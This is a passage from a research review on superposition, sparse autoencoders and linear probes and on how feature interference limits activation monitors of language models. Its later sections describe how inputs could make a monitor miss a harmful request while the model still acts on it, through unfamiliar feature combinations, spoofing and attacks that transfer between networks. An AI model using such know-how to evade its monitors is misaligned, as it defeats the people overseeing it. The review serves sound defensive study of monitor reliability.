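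A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem. In the three-feature setting, the researchers added a layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder, and it recovered the training pairs almost perfectly. But when given inputs with features 1 and 3, it represented all of them using the pairs it was trained on. The limits of a single linear step are therefore only part of the problem, because even if an encoder is flexible enough to fit any training combination, nothing in its training makes it represent a new one correctly.

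Larger simulations used between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, ten of them active at a time. Feature 1 appeared only with features from one half of the dictionary in training and only with features from the other half in the test. The researchers then trained the same simple classifier on each method's output to decide whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5, a task on which guessing scores 50%.

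FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contained the necessary information. With a dictionary learned from data, FISTA reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe with more features. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

More training data helped FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features, the correlation between true and recovered feature strengths for FISTA with a learned dictionary rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. For two kinds of SAE, the correlation levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. For a third kind, it fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

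### Wrong dictionaries as the main fault

An SAE learns a dictionary and an encoder together, so its errors could come from either. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation with the true strengths mostly stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, roughly the same as with the original encoder. When the dictionary was also learned with FISTA, the correlation reached 0.75 to 0.95 at sizes where dictionary learning worked. Varying the penalty λ over three orders of magnitude brought only modest gains.

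The SAEs learned the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the learned directions overlapped with the closest true ones by only about 0.2 to 0.35 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference. FISTA's own dictionary was no better at this size, so learning the right directions seems to be hard for both methods.

With such a dictionary, the list of active features is mostly wrong. Ten features were truly active on each input. A standard SAE activated about 120, and only about one of those was correct. A TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, activated about the right number, but only 3% of its choices were correct. A monitor based on one of these features would therefore get a signal close to noise.

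The TopK SAE was also the exception at small scale. With 100 features, its directions overlapped with the true ones by 0.93 on average, and running FISTA on that dictionary gave a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. Its own encoder reached at most about 0.45 in the separate test of training-set size. This suggests that the one-pass encoder can limit performance when the dictionary is good.

Correlation between features is one possible reason an SAE learns bad directions. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that an SAE with too few features tends to mix features that often occur together into one direction. In its small test, an SAE with enough features learned the true directions despite the correlation. But nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to be sure that an SAE is wide enough.

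Checking the RIP for a large dictionary is impractical because it involves every set of 2*k* features. Nelson and colleagues propose a weaker version that covers only combinations built from codes the SAE has produced, and show that under further conditions it makes independently trained SAEs agree closely. One condition is that no two features always occur together. The three-feature example violates this condition because feature 1 never appears without feature 2 in training.

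Their guarantee also applies only to inputs from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover new combinations of features. Even with the same dictionary, two encoders can disagree about which features are active. Nelson and colleagues construct an example in which both encoders reproduce activations equally well but activate different features on some inputs. Two monitors built on those encoders could disagree about the same conversation, and the reconstruction error wouldn't show which was right.

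### Tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their methods on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained a simple classifier on each method's output for eight text-classification tasks, including topics, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
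|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA codes with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

With Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six, though its average lead over the raw activations was under 0.2 percentage points on both models. The tests show that sparse recovery is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 features.

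Tests on text from the training distribution don't show how any method handles unfamiliar combinations of features in a language model. No public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text, and the true features of a language model are unknown. The evidence for failure on new combinations therefore comes from simulations. Most of these used random feature directions, and a real model's learned directions could make the problem milder or worse.

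### Failures without an adversary

The test inputs in these experiments differed from the training data only in which features appeared together. The features were familiar, had ordinary strengths, and were drawn at random rather than chosen to cause errors in the SAE or the probe. By contrast, the large shifts calculated for linear probes in the previous section required someone to choose the features most opposed to the probe.

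Such combinations also arise in normal use. A monitor trained on malware requests written in English by programmers may later have to classify one that appears inside a legal question or a school assignment. Each concept may be common in the training data while the combination is absent. An operator who sets a threshold on validation data from the same source as the training data will measure the error rate only for familiar combinations, and the rate for unfamiliar ones may be much higher. A large number of active features can serve as a warning, but a new pair of features does not provide that warning.

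In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small, deliberate changes to an input can alter the concepts an SAE detects while hardly affecting the language model's own activations.

### An SAE that corrects its first estimate

Vompa proposes an SAE that uses the loop from sparse recovery. It starts with the code from an ordinary TopK encoder and calculates the residual. It then measures the residual along all dictionary directions, adjusts the strengths by a learned step size and keeps at most the *k* largest. Repeating this several times can remove wrongly selected features and add ones that interference had hidden. In simulations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, the refinement identified active features beyond the limits of a linear reading.

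An existing alternative, matching pursuit, adds one feature at a time. It picks the feature with the highest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation and repeats the process on what remains. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that it never revises a strength it has already set. If two active features overlap positively, it credits the first one it picks with part of the other's contribution, so it sets the first strength too high and the second too low.

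Vompa compared the designs on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. On CLIP, the SAE reproduced 70.0% of the variance with a single pass and 75.8% with 16 rounds of correction. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's version also reduced performance about half as much with 16 rounds as with a single pass.

On Qwen3-4B, every design reproduced about 99.9% of the variance. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised its prediction error (cross-entropy loss) by 0.100 with a single pass, 0.098 with four rounds and 0.132 with sixteen, but by only 0.041 with matching pursuit. Vompa attributes the difference to a few features in the language model that are far stronger than the rest, which matching pursuit can remove before it looks for weaker ones.

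These results measure only reconstruction, and a code can reconstruct an activation well with the wrong features active. Vompa did not test held-out combinations on either model. Vompa suggests that the linear encoder could explain why SAEs fail on new combinations, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that replacing the encoder rarely helps if the dictionary is wrong. Vompa's SAE trains its dictionary together with the iterative encoder, which might also improve the dictionary's directions, but no one has made the comparison that would settle this.

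Iteration also adds computation. Each round of Vompa's SAE takes about as much as one pass of an ordinary SAE, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that FISTA uses 100 to 300 rounds. An operator who chose an activation monitor because it needed little computation would lose part of that advantage.

Language models may already perform iterative sparse recovery internally. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this across their layers. A model that did so could use a feature that a linear probe or a one-pass SAE misses, so it could interpret a harmful request correctly while the monitor classifies it as harmless. It is unknown how far trained language models work this way.

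## Experiments on interference in toy networks and image classifiers

The calculations and simulations so far mostly used random feature directions, but real networks learn these directions in training. The main evidence from trained networks comes from research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool networks. Interference is one of several proposed explanations for them.

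### Early results in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues proposed the link in 2022. They reasoned that interference lets a feature's reading change when only other features' inputs do. In the pentagon, changing only the other four inputs by a combined length of 1 can shift the first feature's reading by up to 1.22.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Toy networks were trained to reproduce their inputs, then attacked with damaging changes to those inputs of up to 10% of the average input's length. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension.

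Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it. They pointed out that a strong version of the idea would predict that a robust network has to represent fewer features, so it would perform worse on ordinary inputs but might be easier to interpret. Networks trained on similar data should also share the same weaknesses if correlations in the data determine how features are arranged.

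Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire examine the strong version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks on 100 features with only 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition through sparsity, varying how often each feature was present from every input to 10% of inputs. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features settled into pairs that pointed in directly opposite directions.

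Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One plausible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps only with the other, and the overlap is negative. When one feature is active and the other is absent, the active one pushes the absent one's reading below zero, where the network's cut-off removes it. If so, the amount of superposition would be a poor guide to vulnerability unless we also knew how the features were arranged. Gorton and Lewis suspect this too, because networks with equal amounts of superposition differed in robustness.

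Sparsity is an imperfect control because it changes the test inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make their result an underestimate. When fewer features are active, more of the network's outputs are at the cut-off, where a small change to the input has no effect.

### Adversarial training and superposition

Their next experiment kept the underlying data the same but changed the network through adversarial training, in which a network trains partly on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues had tried this briefly and found that superposition did fall, but to eliminate it they needed adversarial changes 80% as large as the input.

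Gorton and Lewis trained networks on ordinary and adversarial inputs, weighted equally, with adversarial perturbations whose norm was 10% of the input's. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable to attack than ordinarily trained ones and stored fewer features per dimension. In one ordinary network they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice that in its robust counterpart. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, which also suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

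In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) reproduced the effect in the same kind of toy network and looked for the mechanism. In one test, 30 of the 100 features were strong and the other 70 were a thirtieth as strong. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100.

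Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes fragile features, and that superposition falls because fewer features are left to store. If so, the fall could be partly a side effect of the network becoming robust. However, the test's design makes this outcome likely. At the highest sparsity, the attack's changes to the input have a length of roughly 0.9, while a weak feature's strength never exceeds 0.2. An attack can overwhelm a weak feature directly, even if features don't overlap, and a network that ignores the feature loses very little accuracy.

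### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a network that recognises real photographs, because its true features are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used SAEs as a proxy. They took versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist input changes of different sizes, and trained SAEs on activations from four stages of each network. When all the SAEs were allowed the same number of active features, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better.

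Gorton and Lewis reason that an SAE can reconstruct activations more easily when a network has fewer features and they overlap less, so better reconstruction suggests less superposition. They have no alternative hypothesis for the improvement. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of overlap. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

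Adversarial images also activated more SAE features than ordinary images did, as the interference account predicts. But in these experiments, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make ResNet18 more robust. They accept that adversarial examples may have several causes and that their results can't show how much superposition contributes.

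### A toy task with a known right answer

To show that interference causes a mistake, an experiment must establish that the correct answer stayed the same while the network's answer changed. Stevinson and colleagues designed a task that makes this easy to check. Each input holds evidence for each of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. After any change to the input, adding up the evidence again gives the correct class.

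The network passes its input through a bottleneck activation with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the classes' directions must overlap. It still classifies more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly.

For this network, a simple formula gives the effect of changing the input. Suppose the network currently favours class *s* over class *t*. If input *i* changes by δᵢ, class *t*'s score relative to class *s*'s changes by

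$$\Delta(z_t - z_s) = \sum_i \delta_i \; v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction that input *i* adds to the activation, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Each input's influence on the choice between the two classes is therefore proportional to the overlap of *v*ᵢ with the difference between *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ. Evidence for an unrelated third class should not affect that choice, but under superposition it often does.

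Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane. The first two have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third lies halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so evidence for it doesn't affect the choice between the first two. If its direction is instead (1, −1)/√2, a unit of evidence for it changes the difference between their scores by 1.41. A unit of evidence for either of the first two changes that difference by only 1, so the irrelevant class has more influence than the relevant ones. Both arrangements fit three classes into two dimensions, so the degree of compression alone can't predict which decisions are vulnerable.

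The researchers then used a standard algorithm to search for damaging changes and compared the results with the formula's predictions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for random changes, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Adding a ReLU to the output gave the same figures for the two larger networks.

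This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because in a linear network a good search will find the most influential direction whether or not the classes overlap. An independent replication of the toy experiments found an equally close match in networks without compression, where the attacks failed. It also found that, in the smallest network, random changes that succeeded had a similarity of 0.64 to the predicted direction, compared with 1.00 for the algorithm's changes.

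Varying the compression provides stronger evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tested. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension increased.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
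|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls steadily in every column, although the figures differ between the two studies, partly because the replication trained its networks for longer and searched more thoroughly for attacks. Each step down a column also adds classes, which increases the number of wrong answers an attack can produce. But the number of classes alone can't explain the fall. In the original study, networks with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept only 11.1% accuracy, while networks with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2%.

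### When separate networks share a weakness

Adversarial examples for one network often fool another. The formula may explain this, because it depends only on the overlaps between directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks can have completely different activations and still be vulnerable to the same changes to the input.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from different random starting points and varying the correlations between inputs. With uncorrelated inputs, the two networks arranged their features differently, and attacks on one succeeded on the other 5% of the time. When classes tended to become active in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98%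 of attacks transferred.

The replication found the same trend but a different geometry for paired classes. Stevinson and colleagues report that the network represents the two classes in a pair along perpendicular directions, which keeps them from interfering. In the replication, this happened only when the bottleneck was wide enough. In narrower bottlenecks, strongly paired classes moved towards a shared direction, which makes them hard to tell apart.

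By the same logic, keeping a network's weights secret would give an activation monitor limited protection if someone could train a similar network on similar data. The experiments support this only for small networks with strongly structured data. Stevinson and colleagues also fine-tuned an image classifier pretrained on millions of other images. It reached nearly 100% accuracy, but its class directions were about equally spaced and in a different order on each training run, so the shared pattern disappeared.

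### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches, on standard image collections. They inserted a bottleneck just before the final layer, which computes each class's score along one direction. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the bottleneck had between 2 and 10 dimensions.

In a network with many layers, the simple formula no longer gives the effect of each pixel, so the researchers checked a side effect of interference instead. If an attack makes the network mistake a truck for a car by moving the activation from the truck direction towards the car direction, it should also raise or lower the scores of unrelated classes, depending on how their directions overlap with this movement. In their example, the attack lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

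They calculated the overlaps from the final layer alone and estimated the attack's effect on each score from the pixels. They then measured the correlation between the two, leaving out the original and target classes. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 when no pixel value could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
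|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. Two other kinds of network showed the same trend. One of them, ResNet-50, was at least 94% accurate on CIFAR-10 at every width, so the trend doesn't depend on the poor accuracy of the narrowest vision transformers.

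The pattern also appeared without an added bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, can make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. At a weight decay of 0.1, the setting used in the bottleneck experiments, the correlation was only 0.14. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay to 2.0, the correlation rose to 0.79, and the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6.

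A high correlation between predicted and actual side effects shows which other classes an attack affects, but it is weak evidence of how easily the attack succeeds. An attack on a two-dimensional bottleneck can move the activation in only a few directions, so a close match is unsurprising. In a wide bottleneck, unrelated classes overlap only slightly with the direction of movement, which leaves less of a pattern to predict.

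The last column of the table fits less well with the idea that interference in the final layer is the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap by about four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues instead take these figures as a sign of a specific geometric mechanism. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. If narrow bottlenecks made networks fragile simply by reducing their capacity, both should have risen.

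That argument counts against a general loss of capacity as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck's geometry makes these networks vulnerable. The attacks still succeed when the final layer has ten dimensions for ten classes and so has little need for superposition. This result doesn't rule out interference in earlier layers, which may contain superposition that the bottleneck's width doesn't affect. None of these experiments measures how much interference those layers have.

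In an exploratory test, Stevinson and colleagues took 10,000 images that fooled CLIP's image encoder and replaced the encoder's activations, one layer at a time, with an SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy on these images rose from zero to 1% or 2% in the three earlier layers they tested and to 11% in a late one, where the SAE also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 86%. The reconstructions therefore kept most of whatever had misled the network, even though the SAE had 49,152 features for activations of 768 numbers.

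Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* provides 80 vision transformers trained to repeat the image experiments. Their accuracy on ordinary images is broadly similar to that in the original study, but the release includes no correlations and no accuracy under attack, so it doesn't yet confirm the main finding.

Twenty of the models were trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The strong version of the superposition hypothesis predicts that making a model more robust should lower its accuracy, but with a two-dimensional bottleneck, this training raised accuracy on ordinary images from 54% to 78%. With the widest bottleneck, accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%. Second Look Research suggests that adversarial training helped networks that had learned the task poorly, but doesn't treat the effect as established.

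### When robust networks use more features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features a network used while making the network more robust. This result is the strongest challenge to the idea that vulnerability simply rises with superposition. If that idea were right, adversarial training should always reduce superposition.

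Their measure starts by training an SAE on a layer's activations and calculating each SAE feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total strength across many inputs. The effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Two features with equal shares count as 2, while two features with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Rarely used features therefore add little to the total, *F*. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, Bereska and colleagues could also calculate a reference value from the weights. The SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with this reference value.

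The experiments measured the effective number of features in networks of several kinds and sizes, trained to recognise handwritten digits, items of clothing or the objects in CIFAR-10. On tasks with only two classes, adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice its original value. On tasks with ten classes, it usually lowered the number, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. The smallest single-layer networks lost features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes.

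Bereska and colleagues call these two patterns the abundance and scarcity regimes. In the abundance regime, a network has more capacity than the task needs and can add features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, it has no spare capacity, so it becomes robust by keeping fewer features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. These names describe how the results vary with task and network size, but the experiments didn't identify what the added features do.

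Both patterns appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training cut the effective number of features in the early layers by up to half and increased it in the deepest layers by up to four times. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

This seems to contradict the ResNet18 results that Gorton and Lewis report, but the two studies used different tasks and different measures. Gorton and Lewis's networks sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, a much harder task for a network of the same kind. That task may therefore fall in the scarcity regime, where superposition should decrease according to both studies. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the task or the measure explains the difference, but nobody has done this.

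The result is also limited as evidence about interference, because the measure depends on how often and how strongly the SAE's features are active, but not on the angles between their directions. Forty equally used features in 20 dimensions would get the same score whether they formed opposed pairs or overlapped irregularly. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, this kind of rearrangement was enough to reduce vulnerability. A robust network could therefore use more features and still have less interference, if adversarial training arranged them better. The finding is evidence against the amount of superposition being the cause of vulnerability, but interference between particular features could still be important.

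Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way, because the feature count depends on the SAE's settings and quality. Several of their results don't fit neatly into the two regimes. In some networks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it below its starting point. They make no claim about whether changes in superposition cause changes in robustness.

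### Other explanations for adversarial examples

Of these experiments, the toy classification task provides the clearest evidence that interference alone can cause mistakes. Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They expect its importance to vary, and think it may be the main cause in networks short of capacity and a secondary one elsewhere.

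A well-known alternative explanation, which Elimadi builds on, is that networks learn patterns in the data that predict the right answer but that tiny changes to the input can destroy. Such a pattern could mislead a network even if it had a dimension to itself. Both explanations can also apply at once. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same pattern may be harmless when it is perpendicular to the directions that matter for a decision, and harmful when it overlaps with them.

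Another explanation concerns the set of inputs that a network accepts as examples of a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates how many dimensions this set has and finds fewer in more robust classifiers, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 models, two estimation methods gave about 250 and 150 dimensions, compared with about 10 and 24, respectively, for natural images. An image can therefore be altered in many ways and remain in the set. Like the ResNet18 results, this finding is a correlation with robustness, and lower superposition could accompany the lower dimension or even contribute to it. None of the experiments compares the two explanations directly.

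It is uncertain how much of this carries over to activation monitors. The final layer of an image classifier works much like a set of linear probes, so interference affects both in the same way. But the vision transformers with the highest correlations had an average overlap of 0.61 between classes, compared with about 0.016 for random directions in a language model with 4,096 dimensions. None of the experiments in this line of work tests a safety monitor. Every attack in them succeeds as soon as the network gives the wrong answer, so the experiments also don't test whether a language model could still understand a request that its monitor missed.

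## What an input to a language model would have to achieve

To use interference to hide a harmful request, someone has to find words that activate the right combination of features while leaving the request clear enough for the model to carry out.

### Which activations text can produce

A language model looks up a fixed vector for each token and computes every later activation from those vectors, so it can only produce activations that result from some sequence of tokens.

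There are probably some combinations of features that no text can activate, because features depend on one another. A word that activates a feature for explosives also activates features for its language, its grammatical role and the subjects it usually belongs to. Other features, such as the impression that a writer wants something illegal, depend on the whole passage, and no single word controls them. The number of possible texts is less of a constraint. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ texts of 100 tokens, which exceeds the 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million.

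The features whose directions are most opposed to that of harmful intent may be especially hard to activate in a harmful request. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that rarely occurred together tended to get opposite directions. If the same is true of language models, these features could include those for refusals and safety warnings. A text that activated them strongly might no longer make the harmful request.

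The best evidence that text can push a model's internal state beyond its natural range concerns single neurons, the units inside each layer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of what makes individual neurons respond in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With those descriptions, they could produce text that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. An operator therefore can't assume that a large sample of ordinary text shows the strongest responses an input can cause. Strength matters because one feature at strength 10 shifts a monitor's reading as far as ten equally opposed features at strength 1.

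To cancel the signal in the idealised example, an input would have to control fifteen features at once while keeping a harmful request intact. This is much harder than controlling one neuron, and there is little direct evidence on how far text can do it.

The design of the monitor also affects which features have to be active together. If a probe reads a single token, only the features active at that token can interfere, but if it averages over a whole text, features in different sentences all contribute to the same score.

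### Features that rely on their usual company

The calculations for random directions assume that a feature's overlaps are unrelated to its meaning. Lucas Prieto and colleagues tested a more realistic case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress a list showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and then to reconstruct the list. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known, and they occur together as they do in real text.

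The networks learned to use those patterns. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so when both words appeared in a passage, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared, their contributions to that reading almost cancelled out.

Reconstructing words connected with the Beatles depended even more on context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the network reconstructed more than half the variance, and context improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained the word. Similar passages without the word also raised the reading for "Beatles", but a negative constant and a ReLU kept the output at zero.

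An idealised case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the strengths of *M* features vary together so closely that all their variation fits into *d* dimensions. The best linear network can then reconstruct every feature exactly, even when *M* is much larger than *d*. Its table of overlaps is a projection onto *d* dimensions, so the diagonal entries add up to *d*. Each diagonal entry is the share of a feature's reading that comes from the feature itself, so the average share is *d*/*M*. With ten features per dimension, a feature supplies on average a tenth of its own reading, and the features that usually vary with it supply the rest.

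Weight decay encourages features to rely on companions because this requires a total squared weight of only *d*, compared with about *M* to keep each feature strong enough to be read alone. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words mainly in networks with narrow bottlenecks or weight decay, and language models are usually trained with weight decay.

For a monitor, this geometry is better than random directions on familiar text, because interference tends to support the correct reading, but it may be worse on unfamiliar text. When a feature appears without the features that usually accompany it, they no longer raise its reading, which can then fall below the threshold even if no opposing feature is active. Prieto and colleagues note that interference aligns less well with the signal when correlations differ from those in training. An unusual setting might therefore be enough to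 make the monitor miss a harmful request.

This arrangement may also make spoofing easier. The features that raise a reading are related to the monitored concept, so a coherent text can activate many of them at once.

A feature's frequency also affects whether it shares dimensions with others. When Prieto and colleagues widened the bottleneck, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped. Harmful intent is presumably rare in ordinary training text, which would make it more likely to share its dimensions. But these networks only compress lists of words, and nobody knows whether a language model stores harmful intent this way.

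### Neurons with one job

Some recent research questions how tangled language models are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in an early image model. The essay attributes that model's confusing neurons mostly to flaws in its design, and presents its broader conclusions about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

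In a language model, the activation that a monitor usually reads is a running sum. Each neuron computes a number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the sum. Earlier research mostly studied which inputs make a neuron respond, and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what each neuron adds to the sum, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

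They used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

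The activation as a whole can still contain overlap despite this finding. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such neurons, which all add their vectors to an activation of 4,096 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, those vectors could not all be perpendicular. Conversely, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition, for example when features are perpendicular but don't line up with individual neurons.

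A language model has fewer distinct features than neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers may add the same concept along similar directions.

The amount of interference depends on how many neurons contribute at once. For each token, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends mostly on a small set of strong contributions. A linear probe also adds up the weak contributions, but these should largely cancel if their directions are unrelated to the probe's.

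inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold. The activation became only about eight times wider. If the neurons' vectors were random and equally strong, typical interference would be about half as large again in the bigger model. However, a larger model may also use more neurons to represent each concept, which would strengthen the signal.

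The neuron findings are more informative about what neurons add to the activation than about how they respond to it. A neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the incoming activation, as a linear probe does, so other features can interfere with its response. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

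Neurons could still help explain a monitor's mistakes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Each neuron's output vector is part of the model, so researchers can calculate the neuron's contribution to a probe's reading without first learning a dictionary.

### Keeping the request usable

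The model's later layers read the same activation as the monitor, so an input the monitor misses is dangerous only if the model gets the request from something the monitor doesn't measure, such as another token, another layer or a non-linear combination of the same numbers.

The model may not need the monitored feature to do the task. To write a malicious program, it has to represent what the program should do, but not necessarily that the user means harm. An input could then suppress the monitor's reading for harmful intent without changing the features the model needs for the task.

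*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides evidence that models recognise harm separately from deciding how to respond. The study includes models that other people had modified by removing a direction responsible for refusals. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in these models as in the unmodified versions. A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse while its activations still reveal the harm. To evade a monitor, an input would instead have to make the model comply while keeping the monitor's reading low.

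Any text added to a request also reaches the model and can change what it does. The text might distract the model, so that the reply no longer helps with the harmful task. It might also change the meaning of the request, for example by making clear that the user wants to detect malicious software rather than write it. A low monitor score would then be correct. An experiment on evasion therefore has to check, separately from the monitor's score, that the reply gives real help with the original harmful task.

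### Two readings of harmful intent

If two probes measure harmful intent in different ways, an input that lowers one probe's score might leave the other's high. Llorente-Saguer's study shows how different such measurements can be. It covers 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and extends some tests to 9 billion. A probe trained on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time on average. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught about 80% of harmful ones.

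For four of the models, Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of summarising a prompt's activations. One uses the activation at the last token, just before the model replies. The other takes the largest value of each component of the activation across the prompt's tokens. The directions of probes trained on these two summaries were about 73° apart.

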